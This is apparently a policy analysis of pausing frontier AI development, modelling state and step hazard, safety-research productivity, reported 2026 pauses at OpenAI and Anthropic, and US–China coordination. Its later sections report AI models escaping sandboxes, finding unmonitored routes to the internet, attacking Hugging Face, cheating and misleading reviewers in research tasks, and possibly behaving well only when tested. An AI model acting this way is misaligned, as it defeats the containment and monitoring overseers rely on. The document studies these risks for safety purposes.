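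All these terms slow only the developers bound by them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader still ahead when it restarts can stay ahead using just under 1 percent of its compute for capability research, far less than one eighth. But Gan gets that result by assuming that the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability. Unless a rival with as much compute as the leader had a much tighter limit of its own, the leader would be under pressure to drop the restrictions as soon as the pause ended.

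## Whether faster progress after a pause is more dangerous

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause cuts the time between AI automating software engineering and outperforming the best human experts from 18 months to 11.2. Belrose's case against pausing depends on such faster progress being more dangerous. But faster progress also means the world spends less time with each dangerous system along the way. Which effect is larger depends on whether the danger comes mainly from having powerful systems or from building new ones.

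### State hazard and step hazard

*State hazard* is danger that builds up the longer systems of a given capability are in use. For example, a widely used model has some chance each month of acting against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is danger that comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. Developers run this risk once per gain, whether the gain takes a week or a year.

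Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI, which was a big reason he considered fast hardware progress undesirable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan applies the idea of state hazard to AI systems themselves. This makes moving quickly more attractive, because the systems become more dangerous to live with as they improve.

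Suppose a gain in capability takes 10 months, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. At twice the speed, the gain takes 5 months and the cumulative hazard falls to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If doubling the speed also doubles the step hazard, the total is 0.3 again, and if it triples the step hazard, the total is 0.4.

### Adding up danger by level instead of by month

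Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this reasoning into a general method. Let δ(A) be the hazard per unit of time at technology level A, and v the speed at which technology advances. Then

H = ∫ δ(A)/v dA

because 1/v is the time spent on each unit of progress. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed halves H. In one example, a leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

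They also allow the hazard per unit of time to vary with v^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to speed. Dividing by v as before gives

H = ∫ c(A) × v^(ζ − 1) dA

where c(A) is the danger at level A when v = 1. With ζ = 0, all danger is state hazard and speed helps. With ζ = 1, all danger is ordinary step hazard and speed makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette, where each new technology is one pull of the trigger, whenever it comes. With ζ above 1, faster progress increases the total danger, because developing several technologies at once is riskier than developing them one after another.

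A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, treats this as an argument against pausing and claims that a pause "merely increases exposure time" when danger already exists. But it also quotes the paper's warning that faster growth raises the risk from new technology if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

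The conclusion also applies better to technology as a whole than to AI. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their basic result holds only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. Speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might do more for safety than speeding up everything. A pause on frontier AI similarly holds back one technology and leaves most others alone. Their strongest claim against standing still, that catastrophe eventually becomes certain, is about permanent stagnation rather than a temporary halt such as a one-year pause.

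### A pause that teaches nobody anything

Gan isolates the effect of speed by considering a pause in which safety research achieves nothing. He starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and assumes that it is split equally between state hazard and step hazard, at 0.693 each. He also assumes that the danger per unit of capability grows ninefold over the period, so three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability.

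Now suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start.

- While it waits, existing systems carry a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.028 over the year.
- After the restart, it moves through every level faster than it would have without a pause. This saves 0.201 of state hazard.
- It makes the same gains in capability as before, so step hazard stays at 0.693.

The new total is 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213, which corresponds to a probability of about 70 percent. The pause lowers risk by almost 5 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything, because the developer spends an extra year with fairly safe systems and less time with very dangerous ones.

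A year-long pause helps less if the systems are already more dangerous when it begins. By month 12.8, their state hazard is nearly ten times its initial level, and a year of waiting adds as much hazard as the faster climb afterward avoids, about 0.27. A pause that begins later than that raises risk. If the takeoff period is 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start still lowers risk, but by only 2.3 points, and a pause no longer helps if it begins after month 30.

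The benefit disappears if all systems in the takeoff period are equally dangerous to have around. The developer then gains nothing by spending its time with early systems instead of late ones, and the period lasts 5.2 months longer. If the same total state hazard were spread evenly over the original 18 months, the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe to almost 80 percent.

Gan's main calculation also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the systems built by then are still dangerous, reaching them sooner doesn't end the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result has the same limitation, because in their basic model faster progress improves the chance of survival only if the world eventually becomes safer and safer.

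### Making danger rise with speed

Gan's result for an early pause could reverse if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, as the overhang argument requires. One can test this by changing one assumption, so that the step hazard of each capability gain rises in proportion to how fast the developer makes it, relative to full speed at the same capability level. The hazard without a pause remains 1.386 under this assumption.

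If the developer would have reached a level in month t without the pause, its speed there after a 12-month pause is

r = 1 + 2^(−t/12)

times what it would have been. That is 2 at the start, where t = 0, and 1.35 at the end, where t = 18. The table multiplies the step hazard in each quarter of the climb by the average of r, giving more weight to the more dangerous levels.

| Part of the capability range | Step hazard without a pause | Average r | Step hazard after the pause |
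|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.063 | 1.68 | 0.106 |
| Second quarter | 0.110 | 1.46 | 0.160 |
| Third quarter | 0.190 | 1.39 | 0.265 |
| Last quarter | 0.330 | 1.36 | 0.449 |
| Total | 0.693 | 1.41 | 0.980 |

Step hazard rises by about 41 percent, or 0.287. The total is now 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 + 0.287 = 1.500, which gives a 77.7 percent probability of catastrophe. The pause now raises the risk by almost 3 percentage points, instead of lowering it by almost 5 as before.

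The pause makes no difference to risk if step hazard rises with roughly the 0.64th power of speed, so that doubling the speed makes each gain about 56 percent more dangerous. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the risk is split evenly between state and step hazard. If state hazard made up more than about 62 percent of the total, the pause would lower risk even if step hazard rose in proportion to speed.

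Governments can regulate the speed of the restart. The next table compares the pause with two other policies, again assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Under the first, the developer may use only one eighth of its compute for capability research when it resumes, so it continues at its old pace. The second is a slowdown that holds capability research at 7.7 percent of compute throughout, so the takeoff period ends in month 30. The last column uses the same calculation as above.

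| Policy | Probability if speed doesn't affect step hazard | Probability if step hazard rises in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, then full speed | 70.3% | 77.7% |
| 12-month pause, then the old pace | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Slowdown throughout | 80.4% | 76.6% |

Returning to the old pace gives up the benefit of the rebound in one column and avoids its harm in the other. It leaves risk only slightly higher than no pause would, and the year's research would offset that increase if it cut all later hazard by 2 percent. With a full-speed restart and step hazard that rises in proportion to speed, the research would have to cut later hazard by about 8 percent. The overhang worry is therefore a good reason to limit the restart, but it rules out the pause itself only if safety research achieves very little.

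### Why each step might become more dangerous

Belrose feared fast progress mainly because developers need time to learn from one generation of AI before they build the next. If fixing a fault takes longer than the time between generations, several generations can share it, and each step becomes more dangerous.

Under Gan's equations, a rebound would shorten this learning time. If the rise in capability is divided into ten equal steps, the first takes 6.0 months without a pause, the second 3.6, the third 2.4 and the last about ten days. After a 12-month pause, the same steps take 3.3, 2.2 and 1.6 months and about a week. If developers need three months to find and fix a serious fault, they have enough time during two of the ten steps without a pause, but during only one after it. They can also use the pause itself, but have only the initial systems to study.

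Opponents of the overhang argument can reply that the default pace already prevents most of this learning. Without a pause, each of the last five gains takes less than a month, and three quarters of the danger lies in that half of the gains. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". If developers would learn almost nothing from those systems, they lose little by moving through them faster, and the 77.7 percent in the example is too high.

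The reply is persuasive if finding and fixing faults remains human work. If AI systems do much of it, a correction might take days, and losing a quarter of a month could matter. The reply also shows that returning to the old pace after a pause would recover very little learning in the most dangerous stretch. To have three months with each generation in that stretch, developers would need to move much more slowly than they would have without a pause, which is what Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project want them to do.

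Society also needs time to adapt. Forethought lists problems that institutions would have to handle during very fast progress, such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which society's protections improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology can make catastrophe certain when people would otherwise have had a chance of surviving, because dangerous technology arrives before the protections do.

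Even with a rebound, though, each level of capability in Gan's model arrives later than it would have without the pause. Laws, defences and public understanding that improve with time would therefore be further along at each level, even though the developer is moving faster. A rebound does harm only where people need experience with nearly frontier systems before they can adapt to the next ones. That may well apply to testing a new model for deception, but is much less likely to apply to setting up a regulator or securing a data centre.

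### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could use records of serious failures to study where the danger comes from. If a model keeps causing such failures at a steady monthly rate over a long period of service, there is an important state hazard, meaning a danger that continues for as long as the model is in use. If the failures cluster in training and the first weeks after release, most of the danger comes from the step to a new model. The pattern could mislead, though, because developers fix faults as they find them and people keep finding new uses for old models.

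To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare models that improved on their predecessors by similar amounts but over different lengths of time. In Gan's scenario, restarting at full speed after an early pause raises risk if doubling the speed of development increases the number of serious failures for the same capability gain by more than about 56 percent. A fair comparison would have to account for differences in testing, number of users and willingness to report problems. Even then, ordinary failures may be a poor guide to the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

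Gan's early-pause result assumes that step hazard per gain doesn't change with speed, rather than estimating the relationship from real systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise treat how danger responds to speed as a parameter of their model. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* comes closer to evidence about the mechanism. It includes an attempt to estimate how much research output humans would have to supervise, and evidence that supervision is difficult and that AI progress could keep accelerating once AI does the research. If people can't keep up with the output, that strengthens the case that danger rises with speed, but it doesn't show how steeply.

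Individual incidents are even harder to interpret. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure, but nobody can tell from one case whether slower development would have prevented it. Anthropic's delay of pretraining could offer a better comparison if the company reports how quickly its next model improved and which faults testers found in it, though the evidence would still come from one model at one company after a short delay.

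## What safety research can achieve during a pause

Extra months of safety research lower the risk only if there is useful work to do on existing systems, people and compute move to that work, and the results still hold for later, stronger systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, which provides a little evidence about how companies use such time.

### What OpenAI did with its pauses

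By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had paused and restored staff access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, it found many stuck processes and tried to shut down everything it had permission to stop, though the command timed out. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests and improved its safeguards. Researchers clearly had more to learn from an existing system, but they learned it because people were using the model, which fits Barnett's point about feedback.

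A longer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also halted *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training gives a model tasks to practise and strengthens whatever earns a high score. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

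OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did during the pause. Engineers isolated risky workloads from the internet and from each other. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI also began applying its alignment techniques at more stages of training. But most of the finished work was containment, which limits the damage a badly aligned model can do without making the model better aligned.

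The stricter rules also delayed some safety research. In mid-August, OpenAI had yet to move many experiments with Astra, its next model, to secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first.

Astra then did much better than Sol in the company's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports an experiment using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for harmful cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The pause probably contributed little to this improvement, which OpenAI attributes to several long-running alignment projects, including changes to pretraining, which comes before the stage it paused.

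In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how teams of its strongest models tried to break out of their restricted environments. They escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

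On 22 October, outside reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research disclosed more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

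Meanwhile, OpenAI had shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* quotes Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI. She said the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and permissions, or for telling users what work it had done. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out Astra's adherence to its authorised scope as a major improvement. The newer model may have lost that improvement, or OpenAI may have raised its standard or used harder tests. Only comparable scores for both models could show which explanation is right.

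By 18 November, OpenAI was training frontier models with no live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage of development. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" during research, so it still depends heavily on containment.

The evidence from OpenAI's two-week pause can't prove much about longer pauses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, two weeks would remove about 4 percent, or about 8 percent if all the compute for capability research moved to safety. Nobody could detect an effect that small by comparing two models that also differ in training and capability. We also can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not paused.

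### Moving people and compute

Companies differed over whether a pause was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But Anthropic did pause its higher-risk training environments and redeploy about 150 engineers. That is a large number, but it doesn't show how much safety research they added or what they had been doing before.

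Experienced researchers may be the scarcest resource. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that talent will matter more than money if AI automates research soon, because there would be little time to train people or start new projects. The field could grow during a pause of several years, but in a few weeks it could only reassign the researchers it already has.

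Compute is easier to move. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But more compute may bring steeply diminishing returns. In Gan's model, if safety research gets a share s of compute, its speed relative to the usual 5 percent share is

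y = ½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)

Half of the learning is assumed to need no dedicated compute, because developers also learn from the models they already have in use. If developers move capability research's half of compute to safety, safety research has 11 times its usual compute, but safety researchers learn only about 2.2 times as fast. On this assumption, the hundredfold increase in alignment work that Greenblatt estimates would produce much less than a hundred times the knowledge.

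The table shows the results of Gan's equations for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, assuming that knowledge keeps its full value and that the developer then follows its old path exactly a year late. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 | 57% |
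| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | 1 | 40% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 2.2 | 15% |
| All of it goes to safety research | 2.7 | 9% |

How a company uses the time therefore matters a great deal in this scenario. But the 40 percent figure is an input to the model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's example of regulation, treated that regulation as equivalent to a one-year pause, and worked backwards to get 8.3 percent a month. The table can't be evidence that pauses work, because the model assumes that they do.

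Some of the benefit also comes from moving compute to safety research, which doesn't require a pause. In Gan's companion calculation, developers take this compute from customers, and capability advances as fast as before. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Supporters of a pause therefore need to compare it with moving compute without slowing development, as well as with doing nothing.

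### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems could do safety research, companies could add researchers by running more copies. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems can do this work on ten kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
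| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secretive or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts things it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source provided doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
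| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring of a task instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from Claude or any larger model, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

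Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the alignment failure. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

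The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade the models' other capabilities, but the full study reports that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, and the check couldn't reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Still, the fact that every score fell suggests a real decline.

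For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to achieve this. On deception, the best of the agents' many attempts closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

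The comparison was also unequal. The humans could not improve their submitted ideas after seeing results, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. A second result suggests that the agents can work with little guidance. They did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

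In a test closer to a real pause, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, so the result is weaker evidence about new situations than the hidden benchmarks in the main experiment.

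Reviewers confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents reran an existing method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

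The study supports pausing once AI can do safety research, because the work could then expand without waiting for new people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. But if agents can fix a failure in two days, fixing it doesn't require a year-long pause. A pause would be most useful for failures that have no benchmark yet, or that appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those, and warn that alignment may fall behind capability because developers get feedback on capability more easily. Humans would still have to judge much of the work on these failures, and a pause would give them time to do it.

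### Whether results hold for stronger systems

Chen and colleagues tested their improvements on a model 4.7 times larger than the original, which is a modest test when the original is small enough to train on one chip. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make many models more capable. A safety method could work well on today's model and lose its effect during the training of its successor.

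Safety methods developed during a pause may lose more of their value if developers later switch to a different kind of AI. Forethought suggests that current systems might be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human writing. Safety research that relies on this would be much less useful for a system that learned mainly by trial and error.

Gan models this loss by assuming that knowledge from a pause keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value after capability rises by ΔF. If d = ln 2, knowledge gained at the start of the takeoff period has half its value by the end. He also considers that safety research could become three times as productive by the end, because researchers would have stronger models to study and use.

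The table gives his results for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves the compute it used for capability research to safety research. After the pause, the developer follows its original path one year late. The last two columns show how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent.

| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge kept | Best starting month | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
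|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

If knowledge lasts, the pause should start at once, even if research would be more productive later, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, choosing the best month adds only about 3 points, while losing half the knowledge subtracts about 15 points when the pause starts at once, so finding methods that last matters far more here than perfect timing.

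The best late start is at month 9.2, when capability has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to its level at the end of the takeoff period and safety research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start. Waiting for the full threefold improvement would mean pausing when the existing model is already very dangerous. If knowledge lasts and productivity stays constant, even a short pause with this much safety research adds more hazard than it removes when it starts after month 16.7. Bostrom expects a much larger jump in safety progress once the dangerous system exists, which would favour a later start.

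### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Someone has to decide which research a pause allows. Better methods for grading a model's answers can be used to train it to be more honest, but they can also be used to train it to solve harder problems. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study searched for training methods and kept the ones that scored best. The same setup could search for capability gains if it used different benchmarks. A company with a strong commercial incentive could label much of its ordinary research "safety".

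Banning everything that might improve capability would also stop much safety research. OpenAI needed its strongest models to find weaknesses in its own defences, and those tests also showed how well the models could attack computer systems.

Even honest safety research can build up an algorithmic overhang. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research advances capability a fifth as much as the same compute spent directly on capability research. If that ratio holds at a larger scale, moving capability research's 50 percent of compute to safety would raise safety's share to 55 percent and advance capability as much as spending 11 percent on it directly. In Gan's model, that would support nearly half the usual speed of capability research (√(11/50) ≈ 0.47).

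Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed division of compute before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Making companies publish their safety research would let outsiders check what the research was for, but would also give rivals any capability gains from it.

### Measuring safety productivity

Nobody has measured *safety productivity*, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. Gan acknowledges this and points out that Amodei's confidence in what researchers can learn from today's models does not give regulators a number they could use.

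The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 15 percent with a year-long pause that moves research compute to safety. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes and the full-speed risk stayed the same, the probability with the pause would be about 38 percent. It would be about 68 percent at a tenth of the assumed productivity, and about 76 percent if the research achieved nothing.

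Benchmark results don't show how much safety research reduces hazard, because fixing known faults on a test is much easier than preventing a loss of control. The agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap in a small model within two days. If hazard fell in proportion, those two days would achieve nearly as much as Gan's year-long pause, which removes 89 percent of later hazard.

A better experiment would hold one model's capability fixed and have several teams work on its safety for different lengths of time, with equal staff and compute. The developer would then use each team's methods to train a separate version of a stronger model, along with a control version that used none of them. Outside testers would count serious failures in long, realistic tasks that no team had seen. If the control version fails at a rate r₀ and the version based on m months of research fails at a rate r₁, then

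safety productivity = ln(r₀/r₁)/m

Suppose the control version fails 80 times in a million hours, and the version with three months of safety research fails 50 times. Safety productivity is ln(80/50)/3 ≈ 0.157, so the failure rate falls by about 14.5 percent with each month of research. Testers could repeat the count on an even stronger model to see how much of the improvement remains.

At Gan's rate, testers would need to see about 1,100 failures in the experiment's control version to distinguish the effect of one month's research from chance. For a full year of research, fewer than 20 would be enough, because the effect is much larger. Testers would also have to assume that catastrophes become rarer in proportion to ordinary serious failures, which may be wrong.

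Models might also behave well only because they recognise they are being tested. When Sonnet 5 was aligning Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of tests. An experiment to measure hazard would need the same rule, and a way to enforce it on models that could hide that they had noticed a test.

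## Whether institutions catch up before a pause ends

Safety researchers could start work on the first day of a pause. Governments would often need to pass a law, set up a regulator and hire inspectors before they could make much use of the time, and they have rarely done this quickly.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's powers to investigate these models and fine their developers began only in August 2026. New York moved faster with its RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on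 1 January 2027.

| Period | Months |
|---|---|
| Pause requested in the 2023 letter | 6 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 |
| From the 2023 letter to December 2026 | 45 |
| Pause in Plan A | 60 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to powers over general-purpose models | 63 |

Lawmakers chose much of the delay in these laws, so a pause of six months or a year may not be as inadequate for governments as the timelines suggest. The EU's law entered into force two years before the Commission could use these powers, and New York's took effect about a year after it was signed. These periods give companies time to prepare. Lawmakers could shorten them in an emergency, but governments would still need time to find people able to inspect a frontier developer.

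Governments can probably stop development faster than they can build the institutions meant to make restarting safe. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could, with almost no preparation, order its companies to slow down. But creating an agency that could compel audits might take an act of Congress, and an international pause without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips.

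In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list what an enforceable global pause would need. Governments would register chips, check who buys them and limit their production or export. The chips might also contain tamper-proof limits on large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of this technology isn't ready, and don't assume that institutions are. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the compute limit as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

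### What governments did with the time since 2023

Signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Governments and companies have since had more than three and a half years, although development continued during that time. They have produced the two laws above, some outside reviews of frontier developers, and a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about serious incidents. There is still no binding international limit on frontier development or agreed test for when a more capable system is safe to build.

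This is fairly good evidence that time alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence about a pause, because regulators have had to write rules for systems that kept changing. During a pause they could study one generation of models, and the rules would still fit those models when finished.

New systems and their failures are part of what makes governments act. The US–China plan for an incident channel emerged about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A successful pause would mean fewer alarming incidents, so politicians might move on to other problems. A fixed end date could keep pressure on them, but it would also give developers a date to prepare for.

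### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither description mentions slowing development.

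On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

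Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The same day, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

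All this still falls far short of a joint pause. An incident channel helps when a government wants to warn the other side, but a government secretly breaking a pause would have no reason to use it. The AI talks are also tied to trade talks, so they could fail for reasons unrelated to AI safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new US restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the two countries' improved relations.

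### How long one country could pause alone

Without an agreement, a country's rivals limit how long it can pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American methods and from training on the outputs of American models, and a pause would leave China with fewer of these to copy.

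Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* turns this into a formula. Let u be the ratio of the progress a follower gets from the leader to the progress it makes through its own research. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower gets nothing from the leader, it needs six months to make up a six-month lead. If it gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader (u = 3.9), it needs 12 months, because copying becomes less useful as the gap closes. Gan worked backwards to the 80 percent from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 12 months and didn't measure it.

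A year is about half the time New York's law took, so a country pausing alone would have to prepare its institutions beforehand. It could gain a little more time by protecting its secrets. In the full version of Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity, perhaps through chip controls, adds 1.3 months.

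Some domestic rules could backfire. In one of Gan's examples, a monthly limit on risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent if no rival exists. If a rival is racing and its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, the same rule raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very dangerous, which gives the rival time to build equally dangerous systems.

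### Why an agreement might expire

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so they could in principle wait much longer. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of 24 months with continued safety research lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. This result assumes the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff period. If the other country's systems remain dangerous until it also completes that period, the joint pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 79 percent.

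Each country would still be tempted to continue in secret. The other could respond by restarting its own development, but only if it noticed before the cheater had overtaken it. If chips keep accumulating during the pause, noticing in time gets harder, because a secret programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time to catch up.

Gan gives invented values to the possible outcomes for each country.

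- Both countries pause: 2.5.
- Both race: 1.0.
- One advances secretly and gets away with it: 3.2 for that country and 0.6 for the other.

Let w be the number of months in which the other country can still respond, and m the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance. Inspectors then miss the advance with probability e^(−mw). If they discover it, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

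3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

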